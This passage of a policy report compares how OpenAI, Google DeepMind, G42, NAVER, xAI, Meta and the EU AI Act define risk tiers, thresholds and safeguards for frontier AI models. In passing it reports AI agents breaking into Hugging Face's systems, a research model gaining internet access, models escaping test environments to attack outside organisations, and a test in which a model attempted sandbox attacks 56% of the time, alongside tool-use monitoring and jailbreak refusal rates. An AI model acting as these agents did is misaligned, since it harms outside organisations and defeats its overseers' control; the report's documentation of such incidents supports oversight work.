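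A model qualifies in either of two ways. It can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. In tests led by experts, Astra had done the first of these to a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The 2023 definition required flaws "across all software projects", and results from two products could hardly have met that requirement. The evidence fits the 2025 wording better, though how many systems count as "many" is still a matter of judgment.

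OpenAI was already slowing down because in July its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the break-in and the early findings on Astra as reasons for a two-week pause in some training. Nobody outside the company can say how much of the delay the rating alone would have caused.

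The safeguards OpenAI then required covered two dangers, people misusing the model and the model acting without permission:

- stronger isolation of training systems from the internet and from one another
- automated monitoring of what the model does when it uses tools, with a pause if staff cannot dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes
- training to refuse harmful cyber requests and to respect security restrictions
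- advanced cybersecurity work limited at first to a small group of testers, then extended to more defenders

The monitoring is expensive. OpenAI put it at roughly 20% of the computation used to run the models it watches.

OpenAI also reported that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on classifiers and monitoring to catch the requests that the model itself lets through, about one in twelve in these tests. In a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing their task, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack 56% of the time and Astra never did. That is encouraging, but a capable model might recognize this kind of test.

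OpenAI's framework called for a halt, but OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra. It continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls, and on August 28 it restarted a large training run, four days before it announced the Critical rating. The best defense is that OpenAI had only failed to rule out the capability until then, and had put new requirements in place before the restart. But it set out these requirements in blog posts, and had not made the framework update it had expected to make first. Outsiders had no published Critical standard to check the new safeguards against.

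OpenAI concluded that the safeguards were sufficient for release, so a "Critical" rating does not rule out selling a model, just as ASL-3 did not.

### What the UK AI Security Institute reported

On December 1, three months after OpenAI's announcement, the AI Security Institute, a government body, published its own evidence. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The institute believes the Astra results support OpenAI's Critical rating of both models.

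Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the quickest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computation. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A defended company would be harder to break into, but the results leave little doubt that the newer models are far more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol.

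The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so its result is relevant to the rating, which concerns abilities. It doesn't show whether OpenAI was right to release the models with safeguards on. Assessing the risk of the public version requires evidence about the safeguards, and most of that evidence still comes from OpenAI.

### OpenAI's rules at the end of 2026

As of early December 2026, Version 2 appears to be the latest published framework. In May OpenAI added a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices meet new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) says there that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. In August it promised to revise the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewriting had begun.

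On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments that the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI called this an aspiration and doubted that AI could soon match the rigor of those industries.

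By November 18 it had introduced safety cases in some form. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. The document also discloses that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 because a research model had gained limited access to the internet, not because a model had received a new rating.

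These rules, like Anthropic's 2026 policy, rely more on arguments about a particular system and less on a fixed response to each tier. But OpenAI has kept its tiers, and its policy still requires a halt at the Critical tier, at least until OpenAI publishes a new version.

Enforcement remains internal, with somewhat more outside scrutiny than before. In November OpenAI announced that four organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would place assessors inside the company. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The assessors cannot change a rating.

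The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI had divided its preparedness team's duties among other teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said the leaders for each field report to its head of safety.

### Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels

Google DeepMind issued the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, an entry in a database of AI policies, lists the framework's four original fields as autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. The current version, 3.1, is Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated April 17, 2026.

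Google DeepMind's central term is the Critical Capability Level (CCL), the minimum capability a model would need to contribute to severe harm in a way the company has identified. A CCL is what Anthropic calls a capability threshold, not a step on a single scale, and each field has its own.

An alert threshold is a test result, reached before a CCL, that indicates a model might reach the CCL before the next round of testing. In 2024 Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of further training. By the same arithmetic as for Anthropic's fourfold interval, a model would have to reach the alert threshold at less than one-sixth of the effective compute at which it would reach the CCL.

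In August 2025 Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for CBRN weapons, but Google DeepMind did not conclude that it had reached the critical capability level (CCL). Three months later the company reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the CCL either. The model gave accurate and occasionally usable information, but its instructions were generally not new, complete or detailed enough to add significantly to what an attacker with low to medium resources could do.

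Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached its threshold, while Google DeepMind judged Gemini 3 Pro to be below a different threshold. These judgments don't show that Gemini 3 Pro had less knowledge about weapons than Claude Opus 4.

When a model reaches a CCL, Google DeepMind reviews a safety case before releasing the model to the public. Since September 2025 it has extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research. Google DeepMind (2025) says it also continues to use safety and security measures before a model reaches a CCL.

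Google DeepMind uses RAND's security levels for protecting model weights. Version 3.0 of its framework recommended roughly SL2 for models at the CBRN level, SL3 for models that substantially accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. Anthropic wrote its own security standard for ASL-3 and only later used RAND's levels in its recommendations. An advantage of RAND's levels is that outsiders can look up what SL2 is supposed to withstand. But RAND does not say which models need SL2, so Google DeepMind decides that itself.

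Version 3.1 introduced a stricter standard called Security Level 2+ and, in some fields, added Tracked Capability Levels alongside the critical ones. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, both changes are improvements, but the new governance section is thin and the scheme still depends on internal judgment with little external accountability. Google DeepMind, like Anthropic and OpenAI, therefore largely enforces its own framework.

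### Three thresholds for biological weapons

In 2025, all three companies had a threshold for a model that helps relatively ordinary attackers obtain a biological weapon. The table compares Anthropic's CBRN-3, OpenAI's High rating and the CBRN level in version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the help | People with a basic technical background | People with a basic relevant technical background | Actors with low to medium resources |
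| How much help | Significant | Meaningful, and not otherwise available | Uplift in set scenarios |
| Compared with | Online resources of 2023 | Tools of 2021 | Not stated in the definition |
| What the help leads to | Obtaining and using a weapon | Creating a known threat | Additional expected harm on a severe scale |
| Weapons covered | CBRN | Biological and chemical | CBRN |

Anthropic and OpenAI describe the attacker by knowledge, and Google DeepMind by resources. A model that helped only chemists with doctorates who work alone with very little money might reach Google DeepMind's level, but it would not reach Anthropic's or OpenAI's, because those concern people with basic training.

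The choice of baseline can also affect a model's tier. Suppose a novice has a 1% chance of success with the tools of 2021, 2% with the online resources of 2023, and 4% with the model. The model quadruples the novice's chances relative to OpenAI's 2021 baseline but only doubles them relative to Anthropic's 2023 baseline. Neither company says what multiple would count as "meaningful" or "significant", so the model could be High at OpenAI and below CBRN-3 at Anthropic even if both companies applied their definitions correctly.

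The definitions also differ in how much of the process they cover. A model might help someone produce a pathogen but be useless on how to release it. Read literally, OpenAI's definition covers only creating the threat, so that model could be rated High. Anthropic's definition also covers using the weapon. Google DeepMind considers expected harm, which depends on how many people would try, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they would do. Companies could estimate these quite differently from the same laboratory results.

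The higher thresholds do not match any better. OpenAI would rate a model Critical if it could make a regulated biological agent from start to finish without human intervention, even an agent that scientists have known for decades. Anthropic's 2025 threshold above CBRN-3 concerned help for state weapons programs, and its 2026 successor concerns novel weapons. A model that could reliably produce a long-known pathogen might not meet either of Anthropic's thresholds.

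A chart that put ASL-3, High and a CCL in one row would therefore be misleading. Each company has a point at which it requires more protection against weapons misuse, but a model that reaches that point at one company would not necessarily reach it at another.

### Influence or resemblance

The timing invites the idea that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adapted Anthropic's levels. The documents support a narrower claim.

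In 2023 OpenAI recognized other organizations for publishing Responsible Scaling Policies and linked to ARC Evals' description of such policies, which had no numbered levels. In its 2026 Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says it draws on the proposal for Responsible Scaling Policies "first introduced by METR", the later name of ARC Evals. Anthropic credited the same group, so the two companies' schemes may be similar largely because they share a source.

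The clearest acknowledgment of Anthropic is a footnote in version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, where OpenAI notes that its use of separate reports on capabilities and safeguards "parallels Anthropic's updated RSP". The comparison is to the reporting in Anthropic's 2024 policy, not its levels. Google DeepMind acknowledges Anthropic more generally. Version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* links to Anthropic's policy along with those of OpenAI, METR and the British government. The link shows that Google DeepMind knew of Anthropic's policy, but not which parts it used.

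None of these passages credits AI Safety Levels or biosafety levels. OpenAI's original four ratings were low, medium, high and critical, which are also the standard severity ratings for software flaws. Those seem a likelier source for a technology company than the four biosafety levels, though OpenAI has not named one.

Shared features are now weak evidence of copying because so many developers have them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts 12 companies whose policies include accountability measures and rules for updates, and eight whose policies include conditions for halting development plans.

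## Other developers, from numbered levels to benchmark scores

In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish thresholds for severe risks. Most of the frameworks from developers other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind came after that promise. They range from a pair of numbered scales much like ASLs to a single score on a programming test.

### The Seoul commitments

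In the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), announced jointly with South Korea, each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in France in February 2025. The framework must set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless the company reduces them. The company must also explain how it chose the thresholds, give examples of intolerable situations, and describe what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. In the extreme case, it promises not to develop or deploy the model at all.

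Under the commitments, a company may define its thresholds by a model's abilities, by estimates of risk, by the safeguards in place or by the setting in which people use the model, as long as someone can assess whether a model has crossed them. Levels are not required, so one threshold for each danger is enough. The commitments are voluntary and set no penalty for missing the deadline.

Four more companies joined later, for a total of 20. In December 2025 METR counted 12 published frameworks, which appears to be the latest count. Besides the three companies already discussed, the publishers are Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, NAVER, Nvidia and xAI. METR's undated list *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six signatories with no framework, including the French developer Mistral AI. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that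 runs on its devices.

The figure of 12 overstates how many companies have anything like ASLs. METR found capability thresholds in only nine of the frameworks, and not in those of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia. Cohere's framework, for example, covers serious harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory answers, which call for constant precautions rather than ones triggered when a future model reaches a certain capability.

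### G42's numbered levels

G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, has the scheme closest to ASLs, with one numbered scale for protection against misuse and another for protection against theft. The numbers describe safeguards, as Anthropic's have since October 2024. Separate capability thresholds determine when a model needs stronger safeguards.

| Level | Deployment | Security |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic safeguards for minimal risks | No significant security risk, so G42 may publish the model |
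| 2 | Real-time monitoring, prompt filters, detection of unusual behavior | Access controls, red-teaming, simulated attacks |
| 3 | Red-teaming, adversarial testing, gradual release | Encryption, access that needs several people, no automatic trust inside the network |
| 4 | Maximum safety protocols for high-stakes models | Maximum security measures |

In G42's summary of the framework, the fourth level is little more than a name, much as ASL-4 was in 2023.

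G42 began with thresholds for biological weapons and cyberattacks. A model reaches the biological threshold if it lets someone with only introductory experience of biology develop a weapon, or if it helps design new weapons with far greater potential for damage. Anthropic's CBRN-3 threshold concerned people who might have a science degree. A model that could guide graduates but not beginners might therefore reach Anthropic's threshold and not G42's.

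The resemblance may be partly due to shared advisers. G42 wrote the framework with METR, which had helped shape Anthropic's first policy, and SaferAI, a French nonprofit. An internal board led by G42's chief responsible AI officer oversees the framework, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches new AI safety framework amid global concern* (2025).

### NAVER's switch from models to services

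NAVER, the South Korean internet company, has changed what it rates. Its *AI Safety Framework* (2024), published a month after the Seoul summit, rated AI systems for misuse by whether they served a general or a special purpose and how much they needed safety guardrails. If both criteria indicated danger, NAVER rated the system "high risk" and would not deploy it. To watch for loss of control, NAVER aimed to evaluate its frontier models every three months, or sooner if their performance rose sixfold. Google DeepMind had announced similar intervals a month earlier.

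NAVER's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (July 7, 2026) rates services instead. NAVER explains that its products now combine its own models with other companies' models, and that the same model may need different safeguards in different products. The framework rates each service low, notable or high. The high rating is for services that could greatly affect people in areas South Korean law treats as high-impact. NAVER must assess these services before launch and keep evaluating them afterward.

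The highest rating used to forbid deployment, and now it requires an assessment. The three-month schedule for testing frontier models has also gone.

NAVER rates the use as well as the technology, which is closer to laboratory practice than Anthropic's approach was. But a service rating doesn't reduce the risk from a stolen model, because the thief could use it for something else. NAVER's earlier framework was the only one of the 12 in which METR found no measures to protect model weights.

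### Test scores at Magic and xAI

Magic, an American startup that builds coding models, promised in its 2024 AGI Readiness Policy to add full tests for dangerous abilities, with planned safeguards, once a model scored above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public set of programming problems. The tests would cover cyberattacks, automated AI research, self-replication and potentially biological weapons.

Anyone with access to the model can check a coding benchmark score, so it is a more objective trigger than an executive's judgment. It suits a company that builds only coding models, but it would be a poor warning for a general-purpose developer, because a model could answer virology questions well and still program badly.

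xAI (2025), Elon Musk's AI company, went further and made two scores a condition of release. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions from a set on biology and chemistry. It also had to give dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares what a model answers when asked neutrally with what it answers under pressure to lie.

The first limit measures how a model behaves with its safeguards on, whereas capability thresholds concern what it could do without them. A model with expert knowledge of weapons would pass if it refused nearly every question, while a much less knowledgeable one that answered freely would fail. The limit is also a fairly loose test of safeguards. If a user could keep rephrasing a refused question, and each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, 14 attempts would give slightly better than even odds of an answer. Real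 attempts are not independent, since a filter that blocks a topic will catch many rephrasings, but an average over single questions is still weak evidence of whether the safeguards would stop a determined attacker.

The MASK limit is harder to defend. The forum post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, about an earlier version with the same limit, objects that MASK has "almost nothing to do with" catastrophic misalignment. A model that lied in 49% of the test cases would also have passed. The *AI Safety Index* (2025), in which the American nonprofit Future of Life Institute compares developers, credited xAI with using numbers but criticized it for not specifying what mitigations it would apply if a model exceeded a threshold.

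Six months later, xAI (2026) dropped the numbers. Its new framework, which took effect on June 30, 2026, refers to "risk tiers" for each danger without defining them, and xAI bases its final decision on an overall judgment of the evidence. Much of the new vocabulary comes from the European Union's code of practice for AI developers.

### Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

Under version 2 of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta rates a model's risk before safeguards at one of three levels: moderate or lower, high, or critical. It may release a high or critical model only after safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate or lower. Development of a critical model may proceed only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels".

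Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), which announced version 2 in April, calls the new version more rigorous. The high tier is more rigorous, since it now applies if a model would "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe. Previously, the thresholds depended on whether the model would "uniquely enable" one, and the Future of Life Institute had criticized Meta's trigger as too high. However, the wording on critical models is softer. In version 1.1, Meta promised to "stop development" if it could not mitigate a critical risk. The new condition could lead to the same result, but Meta decides what is acceptable.

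Microsoft rates each dangerous ability as low, medium, high or critical, the same four words OpenAI used in 2023. Amazon has a single critical threshold for each of its three dangers (CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research) and promises appropriate safeguards for any model that crosses one.

### A Chinese framework with three zones

Three Chinese developers that signed the Seoul commitments, 01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu AI, had published no framework when METR compiled its list. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, published one first. It released the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025 with Concordia AI, a Beijing organization that works on AI safety.

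It sets a red line for each kind of risk, marking what would be intolerable, and a yellow line that gives early warning. The lines create three zones. Developers can deploy a model in the green zone with routine monitoring. In the yellow zone they need stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and in the red zone they should suspend development, deployment or both.

The laboratory also applied the scheme to recent models from several developers. It found none in the red zone, but for biological and chemical risks it could not rule out that most belonged in the yellow zone. Anthropic had faced the same kind of uncertainty with Claude Opus 4 two months earlier. Unlike Anthropic, the laboratory was rating other organizations' models and could not make anyone add safeguards.

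| Scheme | What carries the tier | Number of tiers | What the top tier requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | Safeguards | Four for deployment, four for security | "Maximum" protections |
| NAVER (2026) | A service | Three | Assessment before launch, evaluation afterward |
| Magic | A model's programming score | One threshold | Full tests for dangerous abilities, with planned safeguards |
| xAI (2025) | A model's behavior on two tests | Pass or fail | Scores within both limits before release |
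| xAI (2026) | A model, for each danger | Not published | A judgment that the risks are acceptable |
| Meta (2026) | A model before safeguards | Three | Development only if catastrophic risks are acceptable |
| Microsoft | A model, for each ability | Four | Strong mitigations, or a halt |
| Amazon | A model, for each danger | One threshold | Appropriate safeguards before release |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | A model, for each risk | Three zones | Suspension of development, deployment or both |

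### How the frameworks score

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues compared all 12 company frameworks with risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They drew up 65 weighted criteria, scored every company on each, and gave a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores.

Anthropic came first with 34%, and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score a company would get if it matched the best performer on every criterion. The ceiling can be well above the leader's score because companies do well on different criteria.

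| Part of the framework | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Identification: finding possible risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis: setting limits and measuring against them | 17% | 39% |

The ceiling is lowest for analysis, which includes thresholds. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms, so two people could disagree about whether a model had crossed one. Companies could gain more from copying one another in governance than in any other area. For example, Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive in charge of risk, while the median company scored zero.

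The percentages measure what companies have written down. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company's practice may differ and that scoring involves judgment. A developer that neglects its long framework could outscore a careful developer with a short one. A score of 18% does not mean that a company has dealt with 18% of the danger. The researchers work for SaferAI, which had advised G42, so they were not entirely independent of every company they scored. But the finding that companies keep wide discretion is easy to confirm from the documents. It also matches Meta's "acceptable levels" and xAI's "overall judgment", both of which appeared after the study.

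The 2026 revisions do not seem to have fixed this. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that five leading developers had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that these still had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

### Which parts spread

By the end of 2025, nine of the 12 company frameworks had thresholds tied to safeguards, and the Shanghai framework takes the same approach. The Seoul commitments probably did more to spread these thresholds than Anthropic's example did, since every signatory agreed to set them. METR also publishes sample frameworks and offers to help developers write their own.

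G42 is the only one of these developers known to use numbered levels, and Anthropic stopped defining new ones in 2026. A company that sets one threshold for each danger has little use for numbered levels, and one that wants several tiers can use words such as "high" and "critical", which readers understand without explanation.

The biosafety model spread least among other developers. G42's scales have four steps, as biosafety levels do, but this may be a coincidence, since four is a common number and G42's summary does not mention laboratories. xAI's 2025 framework does mention biosafety levels, but in a list of topics its models should not help with, which includes procedures for BSL-3 or BSL-4 work in unapproved facilities.

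## The European Union's legal tier and the tiers companies must define

The European Union's AI Act is a law, so a company cannot withdraw from it as it can from a voluntary framework. The Act classifies AI systems by what people use them for, and separately classifies general-purpose models by whether they pose "systemic risk". Only the second classification resembles ASLs. Lawmakers created a single category for the most advanced models and left companies to define further tiers themselves.

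### Tiers for uses and a tier for models

The European Commission's overview *AI Act* describes four levels of risk for AI systems. The top level covers nine banned practices, such as social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. The second, high-risk level includes sorting job applications and scoring exams. At the third level, chatbots must tell users that they are dealing with AI. The lowest level covers most other AI software, such as spam filters, and adds no new duties.

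One model can fall into several of these levels. A language model is minimal-risk when it suggests recipes but high-risk when an employer uses it to rank applicants. The ratings are therefore of almost no use for judging whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations (FLOP). The model's provider, usually its developer, must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

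The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a general-purpose model belongs to the systemic-risk tier if it is one of the most advanced at the time or has an equivalent impact. Its provider must then also assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists risks such as CBRN incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Most company frameworks cover a narrower range of risks. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025, and Anthropic's 2026 policy has no threshold for cyberattacks.

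### Calculating training compute

Few people could agree on which models are "the most advanced", so the Act sets a numerical threshold. Under *Article 51*, a model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total.

A developer can estimate that total before training begins. The usual formula multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model, mostly its weights) by the number of tokens in the training data, and then by six. Six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four.

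For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the estimate is

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is 3.6 times the threshold. The table applies the formula to other hypothetical models.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Position under the Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 15 trillion | 9 × 10^22 | Just below the general-purpose line |
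| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | General-purpose, no presumption of systemic risk |
| 70 billion | 30 trillion | 1.26 × 10^25 | Presumption of systemic risk |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Presumption of systemic risk |

The second and third models are the same size, but the third trained on twice as much text. Size can also be a poor guide to training compute because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 32 billion at a time would need about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens, less than a third of the threshold.

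A regulator who doubts a company's figure for training compute can check it using the number of chips, their speed in practice and the training time. For example, 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, but achieve 40% of that speed in practice, together perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second and reach the threshold in about 29 days.

### Exceptions on both sides of the line

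A model above the threshold is presumed to present systemic risk. According to the European Commission's help desk for the Act, a provider has to tell the Commission once it knows that a model it is building will be among the most advanced. It can then contest the presumption by arguing from the model's capabilities, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains. For example, a company whose expensive training run went badly might show that its model performs far below the best ones.

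The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It may do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts. The criteria include the model's performance on benchmarks and its number of users, so a model trained with little compute could qualify. The provider can ask for a reassessment, but only with new reasons and at least six months after the designation.

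The Commission can also change the threshold, and must do so when necessary to keep up with changes such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. It has looked into other ways to identify these models. In October 2025 it announced six technical reports on the subject, including ones on compute thresholds, identifying high-impact capabilities and how many people a model reaches (European Commission, 2025).

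### The tiers in the Code of Practice

The Act requires providers to manage systemic risks but leaves most of the detail to a Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Companies may follow the Code or show in another way that they comply with the Act. The Code's safety and security chapter applies only to models in the systemic-risk tier.

Signatories must write a safety framework that defines measurable tiers of model capability for the main systemic risks. At least one tier must be beyond the model's current abilities. Signatories also estimate when they will build a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached, and describe the safeguards each tier will need.

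Anthropic's 2026 thresholds for biological and chemical weapons show how a company might define its tiers. CB-1, which concerns help for novices, could be a tier that Anthropic's models have reached, and CB-2, which concerns replacing experts, could be the next one. Anthropic would then have to estimate when it will build a CB-2 model and plan the safeguards in advance. The Code requires some of the advance planning that Anthropic once promised for its own levels, though it doesn't require a numbered level such as ASL-4.

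The tiers inform a decision required by Commitment 4, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces. Signatories promise to specify "systemic risk acceptance criteria" and to decide on that basis "whether or not to proceed" with developing, selling or using the model. Another commitment covers safety measures throughout the model's life, and a third covers security measures, which is roughly how Anthropic separates its deployment and security standards.

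Companies decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, considers it critical that they must set this limit in advance, so that they can't adjust it to suit a release they already want to make. A company can still choose lenient criteria at the start. Two signatories could also put the same model in different tiers, as OpenAI and Anthropic could under their existing definitions.

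The Code's drafters had reasons to let companies define their own tiers. Signatories to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) recognize that finding the most effective safety methods "remains an evolving challenge", and a fixed list of tiers might have gone out of date as quickly as Anthropic's did. But a company can formally satisfy the Code with a weak framework. METR (2025) published a sample framework based mainly on the Code, with sections on risk tiers and the expected time to reach them, and warned that it did not believe the sample reduced risks to acceptable levels.

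The Code is more prescriptive about who is responsible. Commitment 8 requires each signatory to assign four jobs: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the system works. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) gives a detailed checklist for dividing these jobs.

### Who signed

By July 30, 2025, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Anthropic had committed to signing the EU's Code of Practice, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*, a web page about the drafting groups. The Code gave Mistral AI a second reason to write the safety framework it had promised at Seoul.

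xAI signed only the safety chapter, as GPAI Safeguards reports. Meta refused to sign at all, arguing that the rules stifle innovation, according to CADE's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models now in effect*. Refusing does not exempt Meta from the Act. It has to show by other means that it manages systemic risks, without a ready-made set of commitments to point to.

### Compute or capability as the boundary

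Training compute is a useful boundary because a developer knows it early, often before buying the chips, so the authorities can learn about a powerful model before it exists. It is also easy to check, since two auditors with the same records should get nearly the same figure, and a model that detects a test cannot lower it. Lawmakers in the United States have also used compute thresholds, but set them at different levels.

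The drawback is that computation does no harm by itself. Two models with the same training compute can have very different abilities if one developer removed weapons-related science from the training data. Bengio and colleagues add that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, including using more computation to answer a question. That extra computation can make a model more dangerous without adding to its training compute.

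A fixed compute threshold also goes out of date in two ways. Suppose the best models take 10^25 FLOP to train, and Anthropic's estimates of past annual growth, 4.2-fold for training compute and 2.8-fold for algorithmic efficiency, hold for the next two years. The best new models would then take about 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, so many models far behind them would also be above the 10^25 threshold. A developer could also match the original models with only about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the threshold.

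The first problem worries people who want the tier to stay small. The chairs who drafted the safety chapter wrote in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they had assumed the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, because the Act ties systemic risk to the most advanced capabilities. The second problem matters more for safety, because a dangerous model remains dangerous after more capable models overtake it.

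A developer can also use a large model to train a small one, which may inherit many of its abilities with a fraction of the compute. The Commission's guidelines partly address this problem at the lower threshold. Technology's Legal Edge reports that a smaller variant still counts as general-purpose if the larger model it was derived from met the test.

A capability boundary avoids these problems because it is based on something much closer to the harm. But test results are often disputed, and nobody can run the tests until at least part of the training is complete. With a compute threshold, anyone can compare a model's 3.6 × 10^25 operations with the limit of 10^25.

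Under the Act and the Code, compute determines which companies have to look for dangerous abilities, and the abilities they find determine the safeguards. This is better than relying on either measure alone. If the compute threshold covers a model without dangerous abilities, its developer has to do some tests and paperwork, or argue with the Commission. Missing a dangerous model is worse, because its developer may never test it. The Commission can designate models below the threshold, but this helps only if someone notices them. The threshold should therefore be set on the low side, even if it then covers more than 15 providers.

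### Enforcement in late 2026

The rules for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Models already on the market when the rules took effect have until August 2, 2027, to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand information, access models for evaluation and require providers to reduce risks. It can also fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). No company's own framework exposes it to a comparable penalty.

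It is less certain that the office has enough people. Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) that its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers began. They have to assess arguments from companies with far more researchers and much better access to the models.

An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed other parts of the Act in 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk uses to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It also added a ninth banned practice, generating non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material. It left the threshold of 10^25 FLOP unchanged. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU only gave itself more time.

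The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their extra duties. In October the Commission sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents that summer in which their models got out of test environments and attacked other organizations.

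Those incidents may lead to the first formal cases. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report of December 4 that the Commission was preparing investigations of both companies and might open them in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

The cases would test how far the Act applies inside a laboratory. The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing, so some legal experts doubt that it covers them. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues more generally that the Act may cover models a company never releases. If the doubters are right, the Commission would have little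 power over a model before its release, even one far above 10^25 FLOP, although both companies' models attacked outsiders before they were released.

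## American laws and bills that sort models and developers

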